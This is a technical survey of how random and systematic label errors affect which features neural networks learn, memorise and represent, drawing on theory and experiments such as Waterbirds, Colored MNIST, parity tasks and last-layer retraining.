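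Nonlinearity seems to matter less. Lampinen and Ganguli trained networks with leaky ReLU, a common nonlinear activation function, and again saw learning in stages followed by overfitting, though the overfitting began earlier than in linear networks. They think this is because noise modes can "stow away" on strong modes that the network has already learned.

Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, proved a similar threshold for a nonlinear target built from many hidden features. Each feature becomes recoverable once the number of examples exceeds a constant divided by the square of the feature's strength, and the remaining error comes from features not yet recovered. Their labels are noiseless, and their algorithm extracts features from a matrix of correlations instead of training a network by gradient descent. If random label flips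 at rate $\eta$ multiply every strength by $1-2\eta$, and the $i$-th feature has a strength proportional to $1/i$, then a noise rate of 30% would leave only the strongest 40% of the previously recoverable features within reach of the same number of examples.

### Conspicuous and subtle features

White inputs rule out something that matters in photographs, where some properties vary much more than others. A change of background alters most of the pixels, and a change in the shape of a bill alters very few. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* analyses a linear network with one output and allows the training inputs to vary by different amounts in different directions. After training for time $t$, the network has learned a share

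$$1 - e^{-vt/\tau}$$

of the true weight along a direction in which the inputs have variation $v$. It learns conspicuous directions first. The chance error that label noise eventually adds to the weight has a variance proportional to $1/v$, so subtle directions are both the slowest to learn and the most vulnerable to noise.

The usual remedies for label noise widen the gap between conspicuous and subtle features. A penalty on large weights generalises best when its strength matches the noise. It then keeps a share $v/(v + 1/\text{SNR})$ of each weight, where $v$ is the variance of the inputs along that weight's direction and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the labels. If $v$ is 1 for a conspicuous direction and 0.1 for a subtle one, the network keeps 91% and 50% of their respective weights at an SNR of 10, but only 50% and 9% at an SNR of 1. The conspicuous feature's advantage grows from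 less than twofold to more than fivefold, although the true rule is the same. Early stopping has much the same effect, and its error is within 3% of the best penalty's.

If the background is the conspicuous feature, noisier labels therefore justify stronger regularisation, which suppresses the bird's finer details more than the background. This requires the experimenter to adjust the penalty or the stopping time to the noise. A network that trains until it fits every wrong label behaves differently. More data also helps, because $v$ grows in proportion to the number of examples. If the SNR falls tenfold, ten times as many examples restore the original shares.

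### What makes a feature strong in nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, no single formula gives a feature's strength. Several studies have measured or proved what determines it, but none added wrong labels, so their implications for noisy labels are inferences.

The closest link to linear theory comes from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024), which models each input as the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector and random input noise. At the start of training, a wide network with one hidden layer behaves almost like a linear one. Yang and colleagues proved that the spurious feature's contribution to the output then grows in proportion to its squared length times $n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{other}}$, where $n_{\text{same}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are the numbers of examples with the feature in one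 class and in the other. The core feature's contribution grows in proportion to its own squared length times the size of that first class.

For example, if each class has 500 examples and the background agrees with the class 95% of the time, the count is 475 − 25 = 450 for the background and 500 for the core feature. The background contributes more if its vector is more than about 5% longer than the core feature's. Random flips would multiply both counts by $1-2\eta$ on average, so they would not change which feature contributes more. They would bring both contributions closer in size to the chance errors from limited data.

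Yang and colleagues also proved that slightly later in training, when the minority groups are very small, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features *in the input*. If the core feature is ten times as noisy as the spurious one, its contribution is at most about 0.14, on a scale where the labels are ±1. When they trained a small image network on a version of Colored MNIST, colour almost completely determined the network's output for the first two passes through the data.

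Some features also require a more complicated function to compute than others. The experiments in *Complexity Matters* control this complexity with *parities*, which are products of several inputs that each equal ±1. The product can't be predicted better than chance without knowing every input, so parities become much harder to learn as they get longer. At the start of training with $n$ inputs in total, each extra input in the product shrinks the gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. Imperfect agreement with the label reduces the gradient far less. If a spurious parity agrees with the label at rate $a$, its gradient is multiplied by $2a-1$. With 50 inputs, a spurious parity that is two inputs shorter than the relevant one and agrees with the label 90% of the time would start with a gradient roughly 40 times as large.

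Once the network has learned the spurious feature, the relevant one becomes even slower to learn, because the network already predicts most labels correctly and small errors produce small gradients. If part of the network makes the best possible use of the spurious feature, the gradient that drives the relevant feature is

$$4a(1-a)$$

times what it would be without a spurious correlation. At 90% agreement this is 0.36, and at 99% it is 0.04. Repeating the calculation with random flips multiplies the result by $1-2\eta$, and the same factor applies to the spurious feature's gradient at the start of training. Flips therefore slow both features in the same proportion. If training lasts for a fixed number of steps, though, the feature that was due to arrive later is the one that may not arrive at all.

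With unlimited data and time, the problem largely disappeared in these experiments. Networks eventually fitted the relevant parity perfectly even at 99% agreement, but when data was limited, slow learning led to poor accuracy. With "staircase" functions, in which simple parts help the network learn harder ones, networks learned the spurious and relevant features at the same time rather than one after the other.

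*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) tracks how a network learns two competing features over a whole training run, using data without label noise. Each input is a list of $d$ values of ±1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called XOR that no linear function can express. The third value agrees with the label in most examples, so it is a linear shortcut.

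Early on, the weights on both features grow exponentially at similar rates, but those on the shortcut start out larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The network soon classifies the majority group with high confidence. Those examples then produce almost no gradient, and the weights on the XOR rule nearly stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy approaches 100% in the majority group and 0% in the minority group, even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the minority group's share of the data to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. In their simulations with larger minority groups, networks learned the XOR rule later in training and kept the shortcut.

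For this milder case they analysed a simplified model of one neuron that has already learned the shortcut. The weight on the relevant feature grows at the rate

$$2a(1-a)\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

until it overtakes the weight on the shortcut. Random flips would reduce this rate twice over. They multiply the gradient by $1-2\eta$, and they also lower the shortcut's agreement with the recorded labels, which leaves the neuron with smaller weights and so makes it learn more slowly. With 75% agreement and an initial weight of 0.01 on the relevant feature, the time to overtake would rise from 11 to 68 units at a noise rate of 30%. That is about six times as long, close to the 6.25 of the detection argument. LaBonte and Muthukumar did not make this extension, and a full network might behave differently from one neuron.

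### Does the more predictive feature win in the end?

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on an easy feature that matched the label 65% of the time and a hard one that matched it 90% of the time. The networks learned the easy feature first, perhaps because a probe could already decode it with about 75% accuracy before training. As they learned the hard feature, they used the easy one less, though still more than chance. This experiment is the closest one here to label noise, because a feature that matches 90% of the labels could also be one that determines the clean label in a data set where 10% of the labels are wrong. If so, that much noise did not stop the networks from learning the hard feature.

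Du (2023), in *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, found a stronger preference for the easy feature. Du trained an image network on photographs combined with handwritten digits. Every automobile or cat came with a 1, and every dog or truck came with a 2. The photograph determines which of the four classes is correct, while the digit only narrows the choice to two. In the test set, either digit could appear with any photograph. The network classified 99.7% of the test images with a 1 as automobiles or cats, including 99% of the dogs with a 1, which it classified as cats.

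So the network used the digit first, then used the photograph to choose between the two remaining classes. When Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the class and the photograph only narrowed the choice, the network still relied on the digit. Du concludes that networks use features in order of complexity, regardless of how predictive they are. That conclusion may not extend to noisy labels. Du's digits sometimes left more than one class possible but never contradicted a training label, so the network could fit the labels without going against the digits. Random label errors would make both the digits and the photographs disagree with some of the labels.

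Text has a similar hierarchy of features. In exploratory experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on passages in which two features always occurred together, such as Spanish with computer code and English with prose. They then separated the features to see which one the model had learned. The researchers gave each of 37 features a single strength score, and these scores predicted which feature the model learned in 92% of the pairs not used to fit them. The language of a passage was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest.

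These experiments used consistent labels, but one result suggests how label errors might matter. The researchers added counterexamples, passages in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the weaker one. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training data. If 30% of labels were randomly wrong, 100 counterexamples would become 70 that support the weaker feature and 30 that support the stronger one, a net gain of 40. A network that needed 100 clean counterexamples to favor the weaker feature might then need about 250.

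## What happens once the network fits the wrong labels?

Random label errors weaken every feature's link with the label, but a large network can still find the features that remain detectable. If training continues long enough, it also fits the wrong labels. Mislabelled examples share no property that explains a random flip, so the network has to memorise each one. Memorisation can make the network less accurate on new inputs and may also change which features it relies on.

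### Two stages of training

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that a small convolutional network learns from noisy labels in two stages. Each input consists of the signal patch and the random patch described earlier. Positive labels are flipped with probability $\eta_+$ and negative labels with probability $\eta_-$, both below one half. The network has a set of filters for each class. It applies each set to both patches, sets negative responses to zero and averages the results. Its output is the positive class's average minus the negative class's.

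The proof splits what a filter has learned into a *signal coefficient* $g$, which measures how far the filter has moved towards the signal, and a *noise coefficient* $\rho_i$ for each training example $i$, which measures how far it has moved towards that example's random patch. Averaged over the filters, and up to a small error, the network's output in favour of the recorded label is

$$g + \rho_i \ \text{ if the label is correct}, \qquad \rho_i - g \ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

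The signal and the random patch both help the network fit a correct label, but they work against each other when the label is wrong. The network then fits the wrong label only once $\rho_i$ exceeds $g$.

Early in training, every example produces a gradient of similar size. Correctly labelled examples increase $g$ and mislabelled ones reduce it, so at a noise rate of $\eta$ the net push on $g$ is proportional to $(1-2\eta)n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Only example $i$ pushes on $\rho_i$. Up to a constant factor, $g$ therefore grows

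$$(1-2\eta)\,n \cdot \text{SNR}^2$$

times as fast as $\rho_i$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the inputs. The theorem assumes that $n \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ stays constant as the other quantities grow. At the end of the first stage, $g$ is larger than every noise coefficient. The network then gives every training example its true class, including the examples whose recorded label is wrong.

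In the second stage, the correctly labelled examples have small losses and produce little gradient, so the mislabelled ones dominate. They increase their own noise coefficients and can reduce $g$, though it stays positive. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the network has memorised enough wrong labels to make up a fixed share of the training set. Its test error is then at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min(\eta_+, \eta_-),$$

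or 5% if a tenth of each class is mislabelled. Without label noise, the same network also fits every example, but the signal remains dominant and the test error can be very small.

This lower bound depends on an unusual test set, in which each input combines a correct signal with a random patch from the training set and some fresh noise. If the patch came from a mislabelled example of the same class, the network has learned to associate it with the wrong class, and that association can outweigh the signal. The proof does not cover inputs with entirely new patches, which would be almost unrelated to the memorised ones, so the network might still classify most of these inputs correctly.

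The paper's "spurious features" are the reused patches, each of which belongs to a single training example. The theorem therefore shows that memorisation can compete with a relevant feature, but it does not show that label noise makes a network rely on backgrounds instead of birds.

In a simulation with 100 examples and 10% of labels flipped, accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their recorded labels, fell to zero and then rose, as the theorem predicts. A standard image network trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, with 20% of labels flipped, showed the same pattern. The researchers also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to an output. The highlighted pixels traced wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but were scattered at epochs 81 and 121, with some in the background. These maps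 cover a few mislabelled training images, where one would expect memorisation, so they give little evidence about what the network uses on new images.

### When to stop training

If the two stages are separate, stopping between them should give a network that has learned the signal but hasn't fit the wrong labels. In the theorem's setting, stopping at the end of the first stage brings the test error below $\exp(-d/(C'n))$, where $d$ is the dimension of a patch and $C'$ is a constant. This bound is tiny because the theory assumes that $d$ is at least of order $n^2$. The theory gives no practical way to calculate the stopping time, but a reasonable substitute is to stop when accuracy on held-out data peaks, as is usual in practice.

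Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how much early stopping can improve accuracy. They trained a network with two hidden layers for 200 epochs on handwritten digits, with a share of the labels replaced by a random wrong digit. The table gives averages over ten runs, with accuracy measured on correctly labelled test images.

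| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when the network had fitted 10% of wrong labels | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.0% |

After five epochs of training with 40% label noise, the network assigned 95.7% of the mislabelled training images to their true class. By the end of training, it reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and its test accuracy had fallen by more than 30 percentage points. The test images were ordinary and shared no patches with the training set, so memorisation harms accuracy even without the special test set used in the theorem.

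Noisy labels are enough to find the peak if the errors are random. With two classes, random flips shrink differences in expected accuracy by a factor of $1-2\eta$ but don't change which accuracy is higher. Accuracy on noisy labels therefore peaks at the same point in training as accuracy on clean ones, although the peak is flatter and harder to locate in a small sample.

The two stages also appear in language models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that models trained on reasoning tasks with some wrong answers first learned to generalise and later memorised the errors. By the end, they reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but were still almost perfectly accurate on the clean training examples and the validation set, so memorising errors does not always reduce accuracy on new inputs.

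Networks do not always fit the correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training, and Liu and Lu saw a similar early order with handwritten digits. They attribute the modular arithmetic result to training on the whole data set at each step, which can give mislabelled examples a larger gradient. Full-batch training cannot be the only cause, because the convolutional network in the two-stage theorem also trains on all examples at once, yet fits the correct labels first. In modular addition, neither number on its own gives any information about the answer, so a network has no easy signal to learn first.

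The theorem also covers only random errors. If annotators mislabel landbirds because there is water behind them, the mislabelled photographs share a visible property. A network can then fit the errors by using the background, without memorising individual photographs, and may do so as early as it learns anything else. Stopping training early would not prevent the network from learning such errors.

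### Exceptions to a shared cue

To explain how memorisation could make a network rely more on a shared spurious feature, Qiao and Low compare how many examples a linear classifier has to memorise when it uses the relevant feature and when it uses the spurious one. Each input also has many *nuisance* features, which are random and unrelated to the label. When there are more nuisance features than examples, the classifier can fit any set of labels by using them to memorise the examples that the other features get wrong.

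Suppose that there are $n$ training examples, that the spurious feature agrees with the clean label at rate $\gamma$, and that labels are flipped at random at rate $\eta$. A classifier that uses the relevant feature has to memorise only the mislabelled examples, of which there are

$$\eta n.$$

A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the correctly labelled minority examples and the mislabelled majority examples:

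$$(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)\,n + \gamma\eta\, n.$$

It does not have to memorise mislabelled minority examples, because their wrong labels match the spurious feature. The difference between the two counts is

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

With 1,000 examples and 99% agreement, there are 990 majority and 10 minority examples. The numbers of examples to memorise are then:

| Noise rate | Using the relevant feature | Using the spurious feature | Difference |
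|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

Flips in the majority group add the same number of exceptions for both classifiers. Each flip in the minority group removes an exception to the spurious feature and adds one to the relevant feature, so the difference between the classifiers shrinks. At 25% noise, the relevant feature's advantage has halved from 10 examples to 5. As a share of the examples the spurious-feature classifier must memorise, it has fallen much further, from 10 out of 10 to 5 out of 255.

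Some evidence supports grouping correctly labelled minority examples with mislabelled ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks fit minority examples by memorising them in certain parts of the model. Minority and mislabelled examples both have labels that contradict what the spurious feature would predict.

### When the spurious feature becomes cheaper

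The count matters because of how gradient descent chooses among classifiers that fit all the training labels. For logistic regression on data that a linear rule can separate, it converges towards the direction with the widest margin. This is the same as the classifier with the smallest weights that achieves a given margin. Memorising an example requires extra weight on the nuisance features. If $C$ is the average cost of doing so, measured in squared weight, the total squared weight is roughly

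$$\text{squared weight on the feature} + C \times \text{number of memorised examples}.$$

Qiao and Low's theorem compares the smallest classifier that uses only relevant and nuisance features with the smallest one that uses only spurious and nuisance features. Let $R$ be the squared weight that the first puts on the relevant features, and $S$ the squared weight that the second puts on the spurious ones. If

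$$R - S \;\geq\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

then with high probability the classifier using the relevant features has total weights at least as large as the one using the spurious features. The theorem assumes that the relevant features alone could separate the clean data perfectly with a linear rule. Qiao and Low also assume that $R$ is at least as large as $S$, because relevant features are usually more complicated.

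Suppose $R$ exceeds $S$ by $7C$. With clean labels, using the spurious feature instead of the relevant one reduces the total by $7C$ but adds $10C$ in extra memorising, so the relevant feature gives the lower total. At 25% noise, the extra memorising adds only $5C$, and the spurious feature gives the lower total. More data has the opposite effect to more noise, because the number of extra examples to memorise grows with $n$. Doubling the training set at 25% noise brings that number back to 10. The number shrinks as the two features agree more closely, and reaches zero when they agree perfectly.

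The trained classifier may still use the relevant feature, because a classifier that mixes both features can have smaller weights than either of the two in the comparison, and gradient descent will then favor the mixture. The theorem gives a condition under which the trained classifier cannot rely on the relevant feature alone, but it does not determine how heavily the mixture relies on the spurious one.

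Qiao and Low simulated logistic regression on 1,000 examples in which the spurious features agreed with the labels 99% of the time. Each input had five relevant, five spurious and 3,000 nuisance dimensions. With clean labels, the classifier was almost perfect on new minority examples. As the noise rate increased, its error rose much more on the minority groups than on the majority groups. More training data reduced both errors. In a version with one relevant and one spurious dimension, noise tilted the decision boundary towards the spurious feature.

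They also trained the two single-feature classifiers. With clean labels, the one using the relevant features had smaller weights, but as noise increased, the one using the spurious features tended to have the smaller weights. The count alone would not predict this, because it favours the relevant features at every noise rate below one half. The relevant and spurious features had the same number of dimensions and the same variance, so neither was harder to use.

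### What the count leaves out

The counting argument assumes that the weight on each feature and the difficulty of memorising an example are fixed, but label noise can change both. When labels are noisier, a classifier can put less weight on a feature. The feature then counts less against the wrong labels, so they become easier to memorise.

In a very simple case these adjustments cancel the effect of noise on the comparison. Suppose that each feature takes only the values $r$ and $-r$, where $r$ can differ between the two features, and that the nuisance vectors of different examples are orthogonal and have squared length $D$. The smallest classifier that uses one feature and fits every label with a margin of 1 then has a squared weight of

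$$\frac{n}{D}\left(1 - \frac{(1-2e)^2}{1+k}\right), \qquad k = \frac{D}{nr^2},$$

where $e$ is the share of recorded labels that the feature gets wrong. Random flips multiply $1-2e$ by $1-2\eta$ for both features, so they never change which classifier is smaller. This calculation is not in Qiao and Low's paper. It shows that their conclusion requires something more than random flips and memorisation. In their simulation, feature values also varied within each class, which may be why noise tilted the boundary there.

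Minority error can rise even if the boundary does not tilt. Suppose that the relevant feature contributes 0.6 to a classifier's output and the spurious feature contributes 0.3. The output is 0.9 on majority examples, where the two contributions add, and 0.3 on minority examples, where they oppose each other. If noise halves both contributions, the outputs fall to 0.45 and 0.15. The classifier still relies on the two features in the same proportion, but random contributions from the memorised nuisance features can more easily reverse its decision on minority examples. The tilted boundary is therefore better evidence than higher minority error that noise changed the balance between the features.

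### Stopping before the network memorises

If memorisation makes the spurious feature attractive, preventing memorisation should help. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this with clean labels in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their inputs had a relevant feature and a spurious feature that was five times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. In some versions, the inputs also had random features unique to each example.

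Without the random features, the classifier could not memorise individual examples. It learned the spurious feature first and fitted the majority examples. The minority examples still had large losses, which moved the boundary until the classifier relied on the relevant feature and classified new minority examples correctly. With the random features, it memorised the minority examples instead, so the training loss fell to zero and the boundary stopped moving. Bayat and colleagues proved corresponding results for a linear classifier with a very weak penalty on its weights, as the number of examples goes to infinity. If the random features vanish, the classifier relies on the relevant feature alone. If they have enough dimensions and the spurious feature is large enough, its predictions on new examples follow the spurious feature.

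These experiments prevented memorisation without shortening training. Early stopping also prevents memorisation, but it can end training before the minority examples have corrected the network's reliance on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, even with clean labels, worst-group accuracy was far lower after one pass through the data than after full training.

Qiao and Low's theorem compares classifiers that fit every label, so it does not apply if training stops before the network fits them all. The preference for small weights also emerges slowly. In logistic regression, the part of the weights in the widest-margin direction grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

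The difference of $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ examples still matters before memorisation because it is also how many more training errors the spurious feature makes than the relevant one. With 1,000 examples, 99% agreement and 25% noise, the relevant feature gets 250 recorded labels wrong and the spurious feature 255. Switching to the relevant feature would therefore correct a net five errors, compared with ten if the labels were clean. Early stopping avoids the harm from memorisation, but it does not reverse this loss of evidence for the relevant feature.

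It can also be hard to choose when to stop training. If the validation set has the same mix of groups as the training set, switching from the spurious to the relevant feature raises accuracy by one percentage point on clean validation labels and by half a point on labels with 25% noise. Average accuracy could easily peak for other reasons while the network still fails on the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the failure, but measuring it requires group labels and enough minority examples.

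The measured effects of early stopping are hard to interpret. In Colored MNIST with 25% noise, Qiao and Low found that standard training fitted 74.5% of the wrong labels after 5,000 steps. They treat this as memorisation, but a network that used only colour would match about 85% of the wrong labels without memorising any, because colour in that data set follows the recorded label.

Random flips in Waterbirds avoid this problem, because the background does not follow the recorded label. Qiao and Low used pretrained networks and early stopping on a version that divides the photographs into two training environments. At 10% noise, standard training had fitted only 28% of the wrong labels, but worst-group accuracy was 64.6%, down from 81.5% without noise. Either moderate memorisation is enough to cause this drop, or much of the drop happens before the network memorises anything.

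## Does noise keep a relevant feature out of the representation, or only out of the prediction?

Qiao and Low's Waterbirds networks lost 17 points of worst-group accuracy at 10% label noise. The networks may have failed to learn what the birds look like, or they may have learned it but given it too little weight. A network's last layer is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute, so changing its weights can fix the second problem but not the first.

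### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a method. They train a network in the standard way, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted by logistic regression, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They fit the new layer on a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group, so the background does not predict the label. With clean labels, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits and the spurious feature is gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

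They also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but its predictions usually followed the background when the two conflicted.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared standard training with group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO before the last layer was retrained, and 91.1% and 90.0% afterwards, so nearly all of group DRO's advantage had come from the last layer. Early stopping also mostly affected the last layer and hardly changed how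 well the network represented the relevant feature.

However, Waterbirds is a poor test of what networks learn from labels, because most experiments start from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. Izmailov and colleagues trained only the last layer of such a network on Waterbirds and still reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy.

The Dominoes experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues avoid this problem because they used no pretraining. When the easy digit agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, retraining did nearly as well as a network that had seen only the relevant half of each image. Retraining failed when the digit always agreed with the label and the relevant half was a photograph of a car or truck. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that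 retrained networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations, even where worst-group accuracy improves.

Networks can also keep a spurious feature after they have learned the relevant one. In *Complexity Matters*, a retrained last layer could still decode a strongly correlated spurious feature late in training. When the feature agreed with the label only about 60% of the time, the network gradually lost it. Most hidden neurons specialised in one feature or the other, and retraining the last layer worked by shrinking the weights on the neurons that computed the spurious feature.

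The loss itself gives the network a reason to keep relying on the spurious feature. Suppose that the relevant feature contributes $c$ to the output and the spurious feature contributes $s$, and that they agree at rate $a$. With clean labels, the average loss is proportional to

$$a\log\left(1+e^{-(c+s)}\right) + (1-a)\log\left(1+e^{-(c-s)}\right).$$

With clean labels, the best value of $s$ before the network learns the relevant feature is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, or 2.20 at 90% agreement. It falls as $c$ grows, but never below half that value. With random flips, the best $s$ is zero once the network has fully learned the relevant feature. If the spurious feature follows the recorded label instead, the best $s$ stays the same however well the network has learned the relevant feature.

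### Freeze then Train

*Freeze then Train*, the paper by Ye and colleagues, contains the most direct theory of how label noise affects the representation. In their model, the recorded label $y$ is a number that depends on the relevant inputs $x_r$, and the spurious inputs $x_s$ depend on the recorded label:

$$y = x_r\beta + \varepsilon_r, \qquad x_s = y\gamma^\top + \varepsilon_s.$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors of length 1. The relevant feature's noise $\varepsilon_r$, with variance $\sigma_r^2$, is an error in the label. The spurious feature's noise $\varepsilon_s$, with variance $\sigma_s^2$ in each coordinate, makes $x_s$ an imperfect copy of the label. In the test data, $x_s$ is only noise. The network is linear, with a hidden layer much narrower than the input. Ye and colleagues train it by gradient descent on unlimited data, then refit its last layer on data from the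 test distribution.

A network with a single hidden unit shows what can go wrong. As in the earlier regression example, the unit learns a mixture of the two features. The relevant feature's share is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_s^2}.$$

Retraining the last layer can only rescale this mixture. To give the relevant feature its full weight, the layer has to multiply the mixture by $1/\alpha$, which also amplifies the spurious inputs. If $\sigma_r^2$ is a quarter of $\sigma_s^2$, the relevant feature's share is 80%, and the test error after rescaling is 25% above the best possible. If $\sigma_r^2$ is four times $\sigma_s^2$, the share is 20%, and the error is five times the best possible. A smaller multiplier would amplify the spurious inputs less but leave the relevant feature underweighted.

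For hidden layers with more units, Ye and colleagues proved that when the relevant feature has less noise than the spurious one, the error after long training and refitting is at most

$$1+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_s^2}$$

times the best possible. When the relevant feature has more noise, the error is at least $1+\kappa\,\sigma_r^2/(2\sigma_s^2)$ times the best possible, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the inputs and the learned weights. They conclude that standard training secures the relevant feature only if its noise is the smaller of the two. The change is gradual, though, since the upper bound already allows twice the best error as the two noise levels approach each other.

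In this model, noise dilutes the relevant feature but does not remove it. The damage also depends on the hidden layer being narrow. One as wide as the input could keep the two features separable, and refitting would then recover the relevant one completely.

The theory covers only the case where the spurious inputs copy $y$ together with its error, as colour does in Colored MNIST. If they copied the correct value $x_r\beta$ instead, a single hidden unit trained on unlimited data would compute only the relevant feature, no matter how noisy the labels were.

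Ye and colleagues propose to protect the relevant feature by learning some features without labels. They use principal component analysis to find the directions in which a pretrained network's features vary most across the training images. These directions supply a quarter of the final features and stay frozen. A second copy of the network learns the rest from the labels. The frozen and trained parts contain the relevant and spurious features in different proportions, so a refitted last layer can subtract one mixture from the other to cancel the spurious part. In the linear model, the error then approaches the best possible at almost every noise level if the frozen part contains enough directions. The method cannot help if the relevant feature is too complex to find without labels.

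The table gives results from Ye and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, which kept the share of images whose background matched the recorded label at 95%. Accuracy is measured on clean test labels after retraining the last layer. The images are grouped by background alone, so each figure is the accuracy on the worse of two backgrounds rather than the worst of four groups.

| Noise rate | Standard training | Freeze then Train | Frozen features only |
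|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 2% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 8% | 88.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

The frozen features stayed near 93% after the same retraining on noisy labels, so the fall in the second column must come from what training did to the features, not from noise in the retraining labels. Because the network was pretrained, it could recognise the birds before it saw any noisy labels. The experiment shows that noisy training can damage an existing representation, but not that it prevents a network from forming one.

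In the Dominoes experiments, the noise of both features could be varied between 0% and 20%. Training improved accuracy after retraining by 6.7% when the photograph was the less noisy feature, but reduced it by as much as 12% when the digit was less noisy. CelebA fits the theory less well. Gender disagreed with about 6% of the recorded labels, so the theory predicted that training would be harmful at 10% noise. Training still improved accuracy by 0.5 points at that noise level, compared with 2.5 points with clean labels.

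### When the errors follow another feature

Label noise can also make a network's predictions wrong while leaving its representation nearly intact. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on noisy labels, then fitted a linear model to their hidden features using a small set of clean labels. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they changed 80% of the labels to the next class on the list. A ResNet trained with DivideMix, a method for noisy labels, scored 0.2% because it had learned to predict the next class, but a linear model on its features scored 76.1%. Each wrong label depended only on the true class, so the network still had to recognise the true class to predict the wrong label.

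The result can be very different when the label errors follow another property of the input. Li and colleagues marked one pixel in each photograph and made its location the true label, so location was the relevant feature. They then replaced some labels with the class of the object in the photograph, a spurious feature, much as an annotator might label a bird by its background.

With half the labels replaced, a convolutional network trained with DivideMix represented the pixel's location almost perfectly. With three quarters replaced, a linear model trained on the network's features scored 15.0%, compared with about 10% for guessing. A fully connected network's design makes it better at locating a pixel than at recognising objects. At the same noise rate, it scored only 45.6% with its original last layer, but 100% with a new one.

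Standard training gave a similar split on an artificial task with graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The true label was the largest value attached to any point, and the noisy label was the largest number of links at any point. For two architectures suited to the true task, a new last layer reduced the error by a factor of about 10 in one and about 1,000 in the other. For an architecture better suited to counting links, a new last layer barely reduced the error.

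So whether noise keeps a feature out of the representation depends partly on which feature is easier for the architecture to learn. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, a 2024 paper on last-layer retraining with noisy labels, cites work suggesting that learned features are typically robust to label noise. That may be a reasonable assumption for random errors, but these results contradict it for errors that follow an easier feature.

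### What a probe can miss

A new last layer is a linear probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. For example, a probe for part of speech might detect how common a word is, and a probe trained to recognise birds on the original Waterbirds images could detect the background instead.

Even when both features are available, a probe may favour the wrong one. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty on a probe's weights favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, just as it favours conspicuous inputs in a linear network. *Whitening* the activations, which makes all directions uncorrelated and equally variable, removes this preference. It raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary probes on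 Waterbirds by 13.5 points without any change to the networks. It also improved last-layer retraining on balanced Waterbirds data. On MultiNLI, a text data set where negation words are the spurious feature, whitening made no significant difference to ordinary probes.

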